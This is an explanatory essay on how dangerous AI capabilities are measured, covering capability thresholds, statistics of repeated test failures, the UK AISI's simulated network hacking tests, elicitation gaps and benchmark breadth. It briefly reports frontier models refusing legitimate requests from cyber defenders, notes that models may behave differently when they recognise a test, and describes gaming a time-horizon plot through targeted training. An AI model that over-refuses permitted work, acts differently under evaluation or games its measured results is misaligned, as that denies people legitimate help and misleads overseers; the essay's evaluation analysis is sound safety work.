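It can take a year or more to confirm that capability growth has changed pace, but a company with a finished model needs to know much sooner whether the model is dangerous. Several developers prepare by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they require stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains a table that matches such thresholds with the safeguards Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic made a stricter commitment for itself. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

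A model meets OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking, "Critical", if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

### Ruling out and ruling in

A test can show that a model is below a threshold only if a model at the threshold would pass it. Suppose a test of laboratory knowledge is somewhat easier than helping someone make a biological weapon. A model that fails probably can't help make the weapon, but a model that passes may or may not be dangerous.

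| Difficulty of the test | If the model fails | If the model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Far below the threshold | Strong evidence that it is below the threshold | Almost no evidence, since harmless models pass |
| Just below the threshold | Good evidence that it is below | It may be close to the threshold or above it |
| Above the threshold | Weak evidence, since a dangerous model could fail | Strong evidence that it is above |

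A test far below the danger threshold soon becomes useless, because every new model passes it. To show that a model is harmless, a test has to be hard enough that harmless models fail it.

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how developers combine different tests. The method that needs the fewest resources is to compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model already judged safe to release. If that doesn't show whether the new model is safe to release, the developer can test it for a skill that experts think attackers lack, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. The most realistic method is to have novices attempt a simulation of the attack, some with the model's help and some without.

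Comparing a new model with one already assessed works well when the new model is behind the frontier. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the risk remained low partly because the model was no more capable than Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had already assessed. The most capable model can't be assessed this way because there is no model of equal or greater capability to compare it with.

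Small differences can also add up over a series of comparisons. If a test can't detect a gain of two ECI points, five releases that each gain two points could all pass as "about the same as the last one". The fifth would be ten points above the model the developer originally studied, or more than eight months of progress at the recent pace. Developers can avoid this by comparing every release with the original model.

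### When models pass every quick test

When models start to pass a test meant to rule out danger, the developer loses its evidence of safety without gaining evidence of danger. Anthropic (2026) described this problem in February, when it announced version 3.0 of its policy. Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong argument from the results that the risk is low, or that it is high. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity" and has applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

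Anthropic also supported a large trial of laboratory work, but the results remain ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The delay weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. If a trial shows that an older model helps novices make a weapon, its stronger successors are probably dangerous too, but they might be dangerous even if the older model didn't help.

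Tests of automated AI research have had the same problem. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it judged that the model was below the threshold that then applied, but acknowledged that ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. On one task, where the pass mark was a 100-fold speed-up, the model had reached 427-fold with an experimental setup.

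Once automated tests could no longer settle the question, Anthropic relied heavily on a survey of 16 of its researchers, who said the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. People who use a model every day know a lot about its weaknesses, but these people also worked for the company that wanted to release it. Anthropic still uses judgment to assess newer models. It placed Claude Opus 5 below its current threshold partly because it judged that the model was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers.

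It is hard to measure whether a company has crossed the threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that the threshold refers to AI doubling the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, with 2018–2024 as the reference period. METR later estimated Anthropic's speed-up, but used a different reference period and did not attribute the whole increase to AI. The estimate was also so uncertain that a company with a similar result could be on either side of a twofold threshold.

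News reports can confuse failing to rule out a danger with confirming it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra was at the Critical level. Days later, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that Astra had "reached critical hacking abilities". OpenAI later rated Astra Critical, but its evidence in August did not confirm that rating.

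### How little a few failures prove

Suppose a model fails a test 12 times out of 12. If its true chance of success is *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of 12 failures is (1 − *p*)^12. This falls to 5% when *p* is 22%, so at 95% confidence the true success rate could still be as high as 22%. For *n* failures without a success, the limit is

highest plausible success rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

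An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. At a success rate of 22% per try, ten independent tries give a 92% chance of at least one success. Testers need to see 59 straight failures to bring the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate down to 5%, and 299 to bring it down to 1%.

Repeating a test reduces uncertainty only about that test. A model could fail 299 times on one simulated network because of a single odd obstacle, then break into a different network on its first attempt. Some of the testing budget should therefore go to more networks instead of more attempts on the same one.

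The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, offers an open-source tool called optstop, which is designed to keep running tests whose results are uncertain and to stop once the estimates are precise or stable enough. Near a danger threshold, precision is the better criterion, because five failed attempts in a row give a stable estimate of zero even though the true success rate could still be 45%.

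### Why success can arrive suddenly

Many dangerous tasks consist of a long series of steps, so success can appear abruptly. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each with the same chance of success, and one error ends the attempt. The chance of completing the task is then the per-step chance raised to the 100th power.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing the task | Average steps completed | Chance that 12 attempts all fail |
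|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 19 | 93% |
| 96% | 1.7% | 24 | 82% |
| 97% | 4.8% | 31 | 56% |
| 98% | 13% | 43 | 18% |
| 99% | 37% | 63 | 0.4% |

A tester who counts only completed tasks would probably miss an increase in per-step reliability from 95% to 97%, since 12 attempts would still usually produce no success. A further increase to 99% would raise the chance of completing the task from about one in twenty to more than one in three.

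Real attackers can often recover from an error, which makes the jump larger. If a model detects each failure and can retry the step once, its reliability per step rises from 95% to 99.75%, and its chance of completing the task rises from 0.6% to 78%. A bigger computing budget or better software could allow that retry without any change to the model.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

This arithmetic was central to a debate about whether AI abilities really appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. The paper called such abilities "emergent" because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

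Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. A sum counts as correct only if every digit is right, so steady improvement on each digit produces a sudden improvement on whole sums. When they measured how far GPT-3 models' answers were from the correct ones, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, they also found that the small models sometimes got whole sums right. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two metrics, neither of which gave partial credit.

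They also produced artificial jumps in image-recognition models by choosing a harsh metric. This is strong evidence that a metric can create a jump, though it doesn't show that every jump has this cause.

Later work found some sudden jumps in ability that persist when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. On MMLU and some other tests, performance stayed near chance until loss fell below a certain level, then began to rise. The same pattern appeared on MMLU even with continuous metrics, so smoother scoring would not have given an early warning on that test.

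Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) had more success with a different approach in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They gave models extra training on the task, which made the jump appear in less capable models. In some cases, this let them predict a jump in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. Safety testers could use the same method to look for an ability before it appears in ordinary use.

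The all-or-nothing score often matters most for judging present danger, because an incomplete attack usually does much less harm than a complete one. Partial scores are better for forecasting when a complete attack will become possible.

### Getting a warning in time

In the 100-step example, the average number of completed steps rises from about 19 at 95% reliability to about 43 at 98%, before success becomes common. With 12 attempts, the standard error of that average is about six steps at 95% reliability and ten at 98%, which is just precise enough to tell the two models apart even if neither has completed the task.

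Counting completed steps works less well when one step is much harder than the others. Every model may then stop at that step, and average progress will barely change until some model gets past it. Testers should also run the later steps separately, with the earlier ones already completed, to see whether a model that got past the hard step could finish the attack.

A developer can also add separate tasks just below the threshold, for the same reason that a wide range of difficulty helps any benchmark last. The hard part is knowing which tasks those are. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, groups the challenges in its FrontierCyber suite into four bands of predicted difficulty. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the company estimates difficulty before each run, then adjusts the estimate using the models' solutions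 and partial progress.

Difficulty labels don't always match how hard tasks are for a model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives GPT-5.6 Sol's success rates as 14% on Easy challenges, 15% on Medium and 17% on Hard. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, 30% and 39%, and neither model solved any challenges in the top band, Elite. A warning task that experts expect to be slightly easier than the dangerous one could therefore turn out to be harder for a model, and the warning would then come too late. Using several warning tasks makes this less likely.

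### The UK's simulated networks

AISI's simulated company networks illustrate these problems. A model has to break through a network by finding weaknesses, moving between machines and recovering from mistakes. The Last Ones, one of AISI's earlier networks, involves a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Network | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
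| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The April result comes from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model had completed The Last Ones before, so a chart of complete successes would have shown only zeros. Counting steps gave more warning, because Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, had completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed 22.

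Mythos Preview averaged about 22 steps over ten attempts, but its three complete attacks account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps. The other seven attempts averaged only about 18, close to Opus 4.6's average. Mythos Preview may have been much better at getting past one or two obstacles and not much better elsewhere. Testers should publish how far each attempt got, because an average of 22 could also come from ten attempts that all stopped at step 22.

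Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the office part of the network. Only a month later, a newer version completed the attack in three of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

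The newer version's result on The Last Ones is weaker evidence of improvement than it appears. Two models that each had a 45% chance of success per attempt would still differ by three or more successes after ten attempts about a quarter of the time. The result on Cooling Tower is better evidence, but only if the older model had enough attempts.

By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The first complete success had come about a month earlier. The Decoder described AISI's test environment as saturated and said the new results were so far above earlier trends that forecasting had become unreliable.

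AISI had expected to need harder networks, and one of these, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It has stronger defences than The Last Ones. Unlike the earlier networks, it has no weak route that the designers left for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in without human help in every completed run. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

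GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which puts its true success rate on this network at 78% or more, with 95% confidence. This is strong evidence that the model has the capability, and AISI said the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating. A setup error weakens the evidence slightly. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the models began with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as if they had already broken in. AISI therefore learned more about what the models can do inside a network than about whether they can get in.

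The network had automated defences but no security team watching it, so the test did not show whether the models could avoid detection. It was also smaller than most company networks. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which is the right choice for measuring ability but means the results do not describe the public versions.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are even harder to interpret. Thesis9 notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Zero Energy is also better defended than many real networks, so a model that reliably fails there could still break into a small company with weak security.

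Scores on Zero Energy went from the minimum to the maximum between GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, and its successor. The change was large but less abrupt in Irregular's tests of the same two models, where the average success rate on CyScenarioBench, a set of attack scenarios, rose from 27% to 59%. The jump on Zero Energy is probably due both to a much better model and to all-or-nothing scoring.

Removing the planted route made the network more realistic but partial progress harder to score, because there was no fixed sequence of steps to count. Designers can instead count milestones that nearly every successful attack must reach, such as obtaining a first password or gaining control of a second machine. They could also build easier versions by switching off one defence at a time to see which defences stop each model. AISI plans something similar for the next version, with separate tests that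 start outside the network and from an existing foothold.

Testers could afford more attempts. Constantin gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per attempt as $168 and its median time as 15.4 hours, so 59 attempts would cost about $10,000 and 299 about $50,000. Failed attempts may cost more because they use up the whole budget. Even so, these sums are small for a decision about whether to release a frontier model, and testers can save time by running many attempts at once.

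### Safety margins

A model that tests below a danger threshold may later cross it if users find better prompts and tools than the testers had, or if the developer keeps training it. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's test performance and what skilled users can get from it. AISI's results on The Last Ones were still improving when the models reached their limit of 100 million tokens, so the measured success rates understate what an attacker with a larger token budget could achieve. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

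Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold scaling buffer, so that tests would give warning well before further scaling could take a model to the dangerous level. In October 2024, the company disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer. It could not predict the buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observations and rough predictions. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answered.

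Anthropic also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed elicitation. The trade-off is that capabilities can grow more between tests, especially when progress is fast. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every eight months. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI's estimate three months later was 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded the projections.

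Task length grows by a factor of 1.7 in six months at the slower pace and 2.4 at the faster one. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can complete 40-hour hacking tasks, and expects better elicitation to double the length of the tasks it can complete. If the developer tests every six months and plans for the faster pace, it needs a total safety factor of about 4.8 (2.4 × 2), so it should set the alert threshold at tasks of just over eight hours.

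Because of measurement error, the alarm has to be raised even earlier. For Claude Opus 4.6, the upper end of the confidence interval was 5.5 times the estimated time horizon. A developer who wanted that upper end to stay below eight hours would have to raise the alarm at an estimate of about 1.5 hours, and many harmless models would trigger it. Adding tasks near the threshold would narrow the interval and let the developer raise the alarm later with no added risk.

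Better elicitation during testing also reduces the margin needed. Irregular reports each model's success rate with the agent software that performed best for it. Choosing the best of several results after a few runs tends to overstate the model's ability slightly, but overstating it is the safer error when the aim is to rule out danger.

### False alarms and misses

False alarms also cause harm. OpenAI delayed Astra's release after its August tests, and a delay like that would be wasted if the model turned out to be harmless. Strict safeguards also get in the way of legitimate work. Axios reports that frontier models had often refused requests from many cyber defenders, including when they were presumably trying to protect systems from the attacks the safeguards were meant to prevent.

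Missing a dangerous model can do far more harm than a false alarm, because the developer may release the model without adequate protection. If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the developer should apply safeguards whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 2%.

Few tests can provide that much reassurance. Suppose the developer starts with a 30% suspicion that the model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would succeed on the test 10% of the time while a harmless one never would. After 12 failures, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to 11%, still well above the 2% limit. Getting below the limit takes about 30 failures. Evidence from earlier models and partial scores can save many test runs if it lowers the developer's initial suspicion.

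Developers can also make false alarms less disruptive to legitimate users, which makes it easier to set the alarm earlier. OpenAI responded to the complaints about refusals with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version for defenders it has vetted. Thesis9 describes a similar arrangement for GPT-6.2 Astra, in which approved security users get fewer refusals but OpenAI still monitors them.

How much harm a miss does depends on whether the developer can correct it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards later or withdraw access. It can't do this once people have downloaded the model's weights, so releasing weights calls for a lower limit than 2%. Restricting a frontier model also protects the public only temporarily. In 2025, AISI found that downloadable models trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months, and it has since measured smaller gaps. It does not know whether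 downloadable models will match the recent jumps in hacking ability as quickly.

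## How broad a suite must be

A safety test usually targets one ability, such as hacking, so its makers know what to measure. A suite that tracks AI progress in general could include anything from algebra to making coffee, and each added ability leaves less money for testing the others. The right number of abilities depends on whether models get better at everything together and whether the suite's users need to know when a single ability stops improving.

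### The case for a narrow suite

So far, models have mostly improved at everything together. Epoch AI calculated how strongly scores on pairs of benchmarks correlate across models, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The median correlation was 0.68 or 0.79, depending on whether the two benchmarks were in the same subject category, so sharing a subject made little difference.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* estimates how many separate abilities benchmark scores reflect. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then the sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component captured about half the variation. Its main weights were all positive and fairly even, so it is close to a plain average of the scores.

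The second component was barely larger than random data would produce, and the others looked like noise. It had positive weights for tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights for tests of video, visual physics and the hardest FrontierMath problems. It was called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

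Epoch AI's analysis is good evidence for one broad dimension and weak evidence for a second. Similar analyses of other models and tests have found one dimension or three, so the number isn't settled. Epoch AI also filled in each model's missing scores from the five most similar models, which probably makes the data look simpler than they are.

If one dimension really dominates, a handful of benchmarks is enough to follow overall progress, but a single benchmark is not. When Ho and colleagues used individual benchmarks to predict METR's time horizons, SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench did worse than guessing the average for every model. The SWE-bench Verified result is surprising because that benchmark and METR's suite both consist largely of programming tasks, though few models had both measures.

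### What correlations leave out

Epoch AI warns that scores on different benchmarks can be strongly correlated when the data cover many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Similarly, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 5 to 15 because both grow with age, but height barely predicts vocabulary in a class of ten-year-olds.

Growth over time can make unrelated abilities look strongly correlated. Suppose two abilities have nothing in common except that each grows by one unit a year, and that models typically differ from each trend by half a unit, at random. The correlation between the two abilities would be about 0.25 among models whose releases are spread evenly over one year, and 0.84 if the releases are spread evenly over four years.

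If one of these abilities stopped growing for a year while the other continued, the correlation over all five years would be 0.87, compared with 0.89 if both had kept growing. A correlation calculated over several years of models therefore barely changes when one ability plateaus, so a high value is no reason to stop testing that ability separately.

Correlations also cover only the abilities that somebody has tested. METR (2026) says that it and most other benchmark developers mostly make tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. Abilities that aren't expected to improve soon will therefore tend to have few benchmarks. Epoch AI also suspects a bias in the other direction, because benchmarks attract more attention when the top models do badly on them.

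Principal component analysis is similarly limited, because it can find a separate ability only if several benchmarks test it. The agent side of "Claudiness" appeared in four benchmarks: one of office work, two of computer use and one based on the factory-building game Factorio. If only one benchmark in the collection had tested judgment about research, any distinctive pattern in its scores would have looked like noise.

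### Why scores move together

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant dimension. In what it calls a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work to improve, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

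AI systems' abilities have at times been narrow and at times broad. AlphaGo was better than any person at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

A narrow suite would remain a good guide in a deep world, but in a contingent world scores keep rising together only while developers keep investing in every ability. If a company stopped paying for training data in one field, its models' scores in that field would plateau, and past correlations would not have predicted it.

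Epoch AI considers "Claudiness" slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Ho and colleagues found a related pattern in the scores that their single capability number predicted badly. Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench.

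A more direct test would be to write an uncontaminated benchmark for something unusual and see whether its scores follow the general dimension. But as Epoch AI points out, outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they don't know what counts as unusual.

### How an average hides a stall

An index can rise at its normal pace while one of its component scores does not change. The table shows hypothetical one-year gains, in points, for a suite with five equally weighted domains.

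| Domain | All five grow | Judgment stops | Judgment stops, two others speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Mathematics | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Science questions | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Computer use | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Judgment | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 10 | 8 | 10 |

In the last column, the average shows no change. In the middle column, it grows a fifth more slowly. With quarterly scores and the error assumed in the earlier calculation of plateaus, testers would need nine scores to have a better than even chance of detecting that slowdown. Using only the judgment scores, with the same error, they would have an 86% chance of detecting the halt after four scores.

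Real indices can hide more than this, because their weights depend on which benchmarks exist. If only two of 40 benchmarks tested judgment and progress on those two stopped completely, the average gain would fall only from 10 points to 9.5. The newest version of the ECI allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others, so it could treat a test that stopped following the rest as noisy and give it less weight.

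A single index can understate what a specialised model can do. Epoch AI says that a highly specialised model may get a low score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) despite being very capable in its own field. Designers who want a suite to detect unusual abilities should therefore report a score for each domain alongside the average.

### Evidence of uneven progress

In July 2025, METR compared time horizons on nine benchmarks covering scientific reasoning, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving. The horizons generally grew at rates similar to the one on its software tasks, where they doubled every seven months. This supports using a narrow suite to measure the pace of progress, although METR's main analysis left out benchmarks where the time a task takes humans hardly predicted whether models succeeded.

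Time horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, which METR attributes to problems such as poor perception. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so if horizons in both software and visual computer use double every seven months, visual computer use is three to four years behind. METR also puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

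*The “Length” of “Horizons”* argues that task length is probably a poor way to compare AI performance across a wide range of domains, and that even "coding" and "computer use" are odd categories. This objection weakens comparisons of horizon levels more than comparisons of growth rates. If human hours measure something different in each field, a 40-fold gap between fields is hard to interpret, but a field whose horizon stops growing has still stalled by its own measure.

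METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, looks for unevenness within AI research. It includes the two judgment tasks described earlier, designing AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. Models did badly on both, according to Newsroom America. METR's own summary also mentions limits in judgment alongside the models' strengths.

Scoring philosophical arguments is probably the better of the two tasks for tracking growth. If every model's designs fall below the line for "useful", testers can't tell whether the ability has stalled or is improving but still below that line. A graded score would help, as would knowing how many designs by human researchers the same judges would call useful. In METR's earlier study, the maintainers who judged code rejected about a third of the human fixes too.

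Progress is uneven even within one company's research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents contribute to the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). They completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Someone who saw only the 46% would not know that agents already handled one part of the job fairly well and mostly failed at another.

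### Reliability on easy tasks

A suite also needs to cover how consistently models succeed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in 136 families of four closely related questions.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure, which requires consistent success across repeated tries and related questions. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra as the best, at 92.4%. Given four tries, each of the five could solve something in every family of related questions, so they mostly had the abilities but did not use them consistently.

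Independent errors alone would explain much of the fall, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The strict measure is still useful because it increases headroom from about three points to 14 without adding harder questions. It also separates models that would otherwise look alike. Across the 18 models, the gap between the rate of succeeding at least once and the rate of succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

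Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the scores reflect known weak spots rather than reliability on easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. That fits METR's finding about visual computer use, but the exam covers only one point in time, and only repeated tests would show whether vision has stalled or is catching up.

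### Four ways to choose what to cover

A team can start from a list of human abilities, such as those psychologists took decades to develop. Kelly and colleagues made a shorter list for AI by collecting widely shared examples of models failing at simple things, writing 500 pilot prompts and sorting them into 23 narrow skills. A list like this exposes gaps in a suite. In their finished exam, three of the 23 skills, including analogical reasoning, had no questions.

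The exam leaves out anything that takes more than one exchange, such as using tools or carrying out a long project. A deeper problem with lists of human abilities is that skills that go together in people may not go together in AI. A model might prove theorems but count mugs incorrectly, so one test of "reasoning" or "vision" may not represent the whole category. A list of human abilities would also omit any that only AI needs, such as coordinating a thousand copies of itself.

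Job tasks weighted by economic value are closer to what customers care about. SWE-Lancer, for example, consists of freelance programming jobs with known prices. Weighting the jobs by price shows how much paid work a model could do, but price is a poor guide to difficulty. OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed, and METR says it still doesn't know why.

Weighting jobs by price, as SWE-Lancer does, also makes the score less precise, because a few expensive jobs can decide it. One $10,000 job counts as much as 100 jobs worth $100 each. SWE-Lancer also leaves out occupations other than software engineering, as well as work that nobody sells by the piece, such as deciding which project to start.

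A threat model describes how AI could cause a particular harm, and a team can test the abilities that the harm would require. METR's November update does this for the automation of AI research. The method gives a clear reason for every task, and it is the right one for a danger threshold. But the suite depends on the threat model being right. METR's earlier suite consisted mainly of technical tasks that a computer could score, and METR later added judgment, which research also requires. A suite built around automated research would also miss a plateau in an area such as robotics, which isn't part of the threat.

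The fourth option is to base the decision on data, by fitting an ability profile to each model's existing scores. Epoch AI's two components are a simple profile, and the four-ability extension of the ECI is a more elaborate one. Fitted profiles are good at finding redundant tests. If two benchmarks always rank models the same way, the team can usually drop one and spend the money elsewhere.

They leave out anything that existing benchmarks don't measure. Their axes may also reflect companies more than abilities. The "Claudiness" axis combines skill at computer use with weak vision because Anthropic's models happened to have both. It could disappear if Anthropic improved its models' vision.

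These methods work best in sequence. The team first uses the suite's purpose, whether it concerns a threat or a kind of work, to decide which abilities the suite must include. It then checks a list of human abilities for any it missed, and uses a fitted profile to find tests that provide the same information. The profile should never be the only reason to drop an ability, because a broad suite is meant to detect when abilities that have always risen together stop doing so.

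### Breadth against precision

With a fixed number of items, covering more domains means measuring each one less precisely. In Humanity's First Exam, for example, only two of the 136 families test causal reasoning. If a model has an 86% chance of solving each family, the standard error is about three percentage points for its overall score and about 25 for its causal reasoning score.

How much this matters depends on how long testers are willing to wait. Suppose a team can use at most 360 items and spreads each domain's items over three levels of difficulty, as in the earlier example with 100 items. Capability in every domain has been growing by 0.55 units a year, then stops growing in one. The table extends the earlier calculations, using the same two-standard-error rule for detecting a halt.

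| Domains | Items in each | Error of each score (units) | Quarterly scores for an 80% chance of detecting the halt | Chance of a false alarm somewhere at one check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 0.04 | 3 | 2% |
| 5 | 72 | 0.10 | 4 | 11% |
| 10 | 36 | 0.14 | 5 | 21% |
| 20 | 18 | 0.20 | 6 | 37% |
| 40 | 9 | 0.28 | 8 | 60% |

Broadening a suite from five domains to 40 only doubles the number of scores needed, because the precision of a slope improves very quickly as the scores cover a longer period. The delay in detecting a halt grows roughly with the cube root of the number of domains. But a team that never tests a domain will not detect a halt there, however long it waits.

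False alarms are the larger problem. With 20 domains, there is a 37% chance that at least one will appear to have slowed when none has. Requiring a gap of 2.8 standard errors instead of two lowers this to about 5%, but takes roughly one more quarterly score. Testers could instead keep the threshold at two and run more items in any domain that raises an alarm, which takes less work than building every domain to the higher standard.

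Items cost more in some domains than in others, although the calculation assumes equal costs. A computer can grade thousands of programming answers cheaply, while judging an experimental design takes an expert's time. If an item that tests judgment costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, the budget for 72 ordinary items buys only seven judgment items, and a clear result takes about nine quarterly scores instead of four. A team that thinks judgment is the ability most likely to stall should give it more than an equal share of the budget.

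Thin coverage can also make a weakness in one subject look like a general limit on task length. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that this may have happened to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which failed all six tasks lasting two to four hours. Most of them were hacking contests, and the essay suggests that Anthropic had been cautious about training that skill. If so, a developer could lengthen its model's measured horizon simply by training on such contests. A suite therefore needs items at several levels of difficulty in every subject, and from several subjects at every level.

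### A minimum set for detecting plateaus

To detect plateaus with few domains, a team should choose domains in which AI is likely to progress at different rates. A team can identify such domains from the main arguments about why AI progress might stall. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, perception lags behind work with text, and abilities may improve only when developers train for them. Progress on long projects could also stall separately if small errors build up.

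A reasonable minimum is five domains. One serves as the base, for instance text-only programming tasks that take a person an hour or two and that a computer can check. Each of the other four differs from the base mainly in one respect, so if progress stalls in one of them, that difference may be the cause.

| Difference from the base | Possible tasks | What a stall in this domain alone would suggest |
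|---|---|---|
| People grade the work | Designing an experiment or an evaluation | Gains from checkable tasks are not spreading to judgment |
| The input is visual | Operating a program from pictures of its screen | Perception is holding models back |
| The work takes much longer | A programming project lasting a week or more | Models can't keep a long project on course |
| Developers are unlikely to have trained for it | Programming in a newly invented language | Each ability has to be trained separately |

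If only the base kept rising, it would most likely be because developers were improving what they could most easily train. If all five stopped rising together and the tests still had room for higher scores, a general plateau would be the leading explanation.

Each domain needs two benchmarks with different authors and graders, because flat scores on a single benchmark could be due to a fault in the benchmark. If a domain has 72 items, each benchmark gets 36, which is enough to detect a complete halt in progress on either one after about five quarterly scores. Testers should run every item several times and report both the average score and the share of items that a model always gets right. If the average is flat but that share is still rising, the domain has not reached a plateau.

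Five domains leave out many areas, including robotics, persuasion and most paid work. Users who care about any of these can add a domain. Going from five domains to six with the same number of items would lengthen the wait for a clear result by only about 6%.

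## Renewing tests and measuring without a ceiling

Even a well-chosen suite runs out of hard items, sometimes before it is finished. METR and Epoch AI built MirrorCode, a set of tasks in which models rebuild existing software. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program, a task that Epoch AI thought would take an engineer weeks. Replying to the essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a METR employee wrote that models seemed to have partly saturated MirrorCode during its development. Designers can respond by replacing items faster or by using a measure with no maximum score.

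### Refreshed question sets

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) has an unusually explicit rule for replacing its questions. Each monthly update replaces about a sixth of the 1,000 questions, so the whole set turns over in about six months. The team mainly replaces the oldest and easiest tasks, keeps new questions private for a month, and aims loosely for a success rate of 30–70% among the top models. Upkeep is modest, since at most 50 models answer 200 questions a month and software writes many of the questions, for instance by adding typos to new abstracts.

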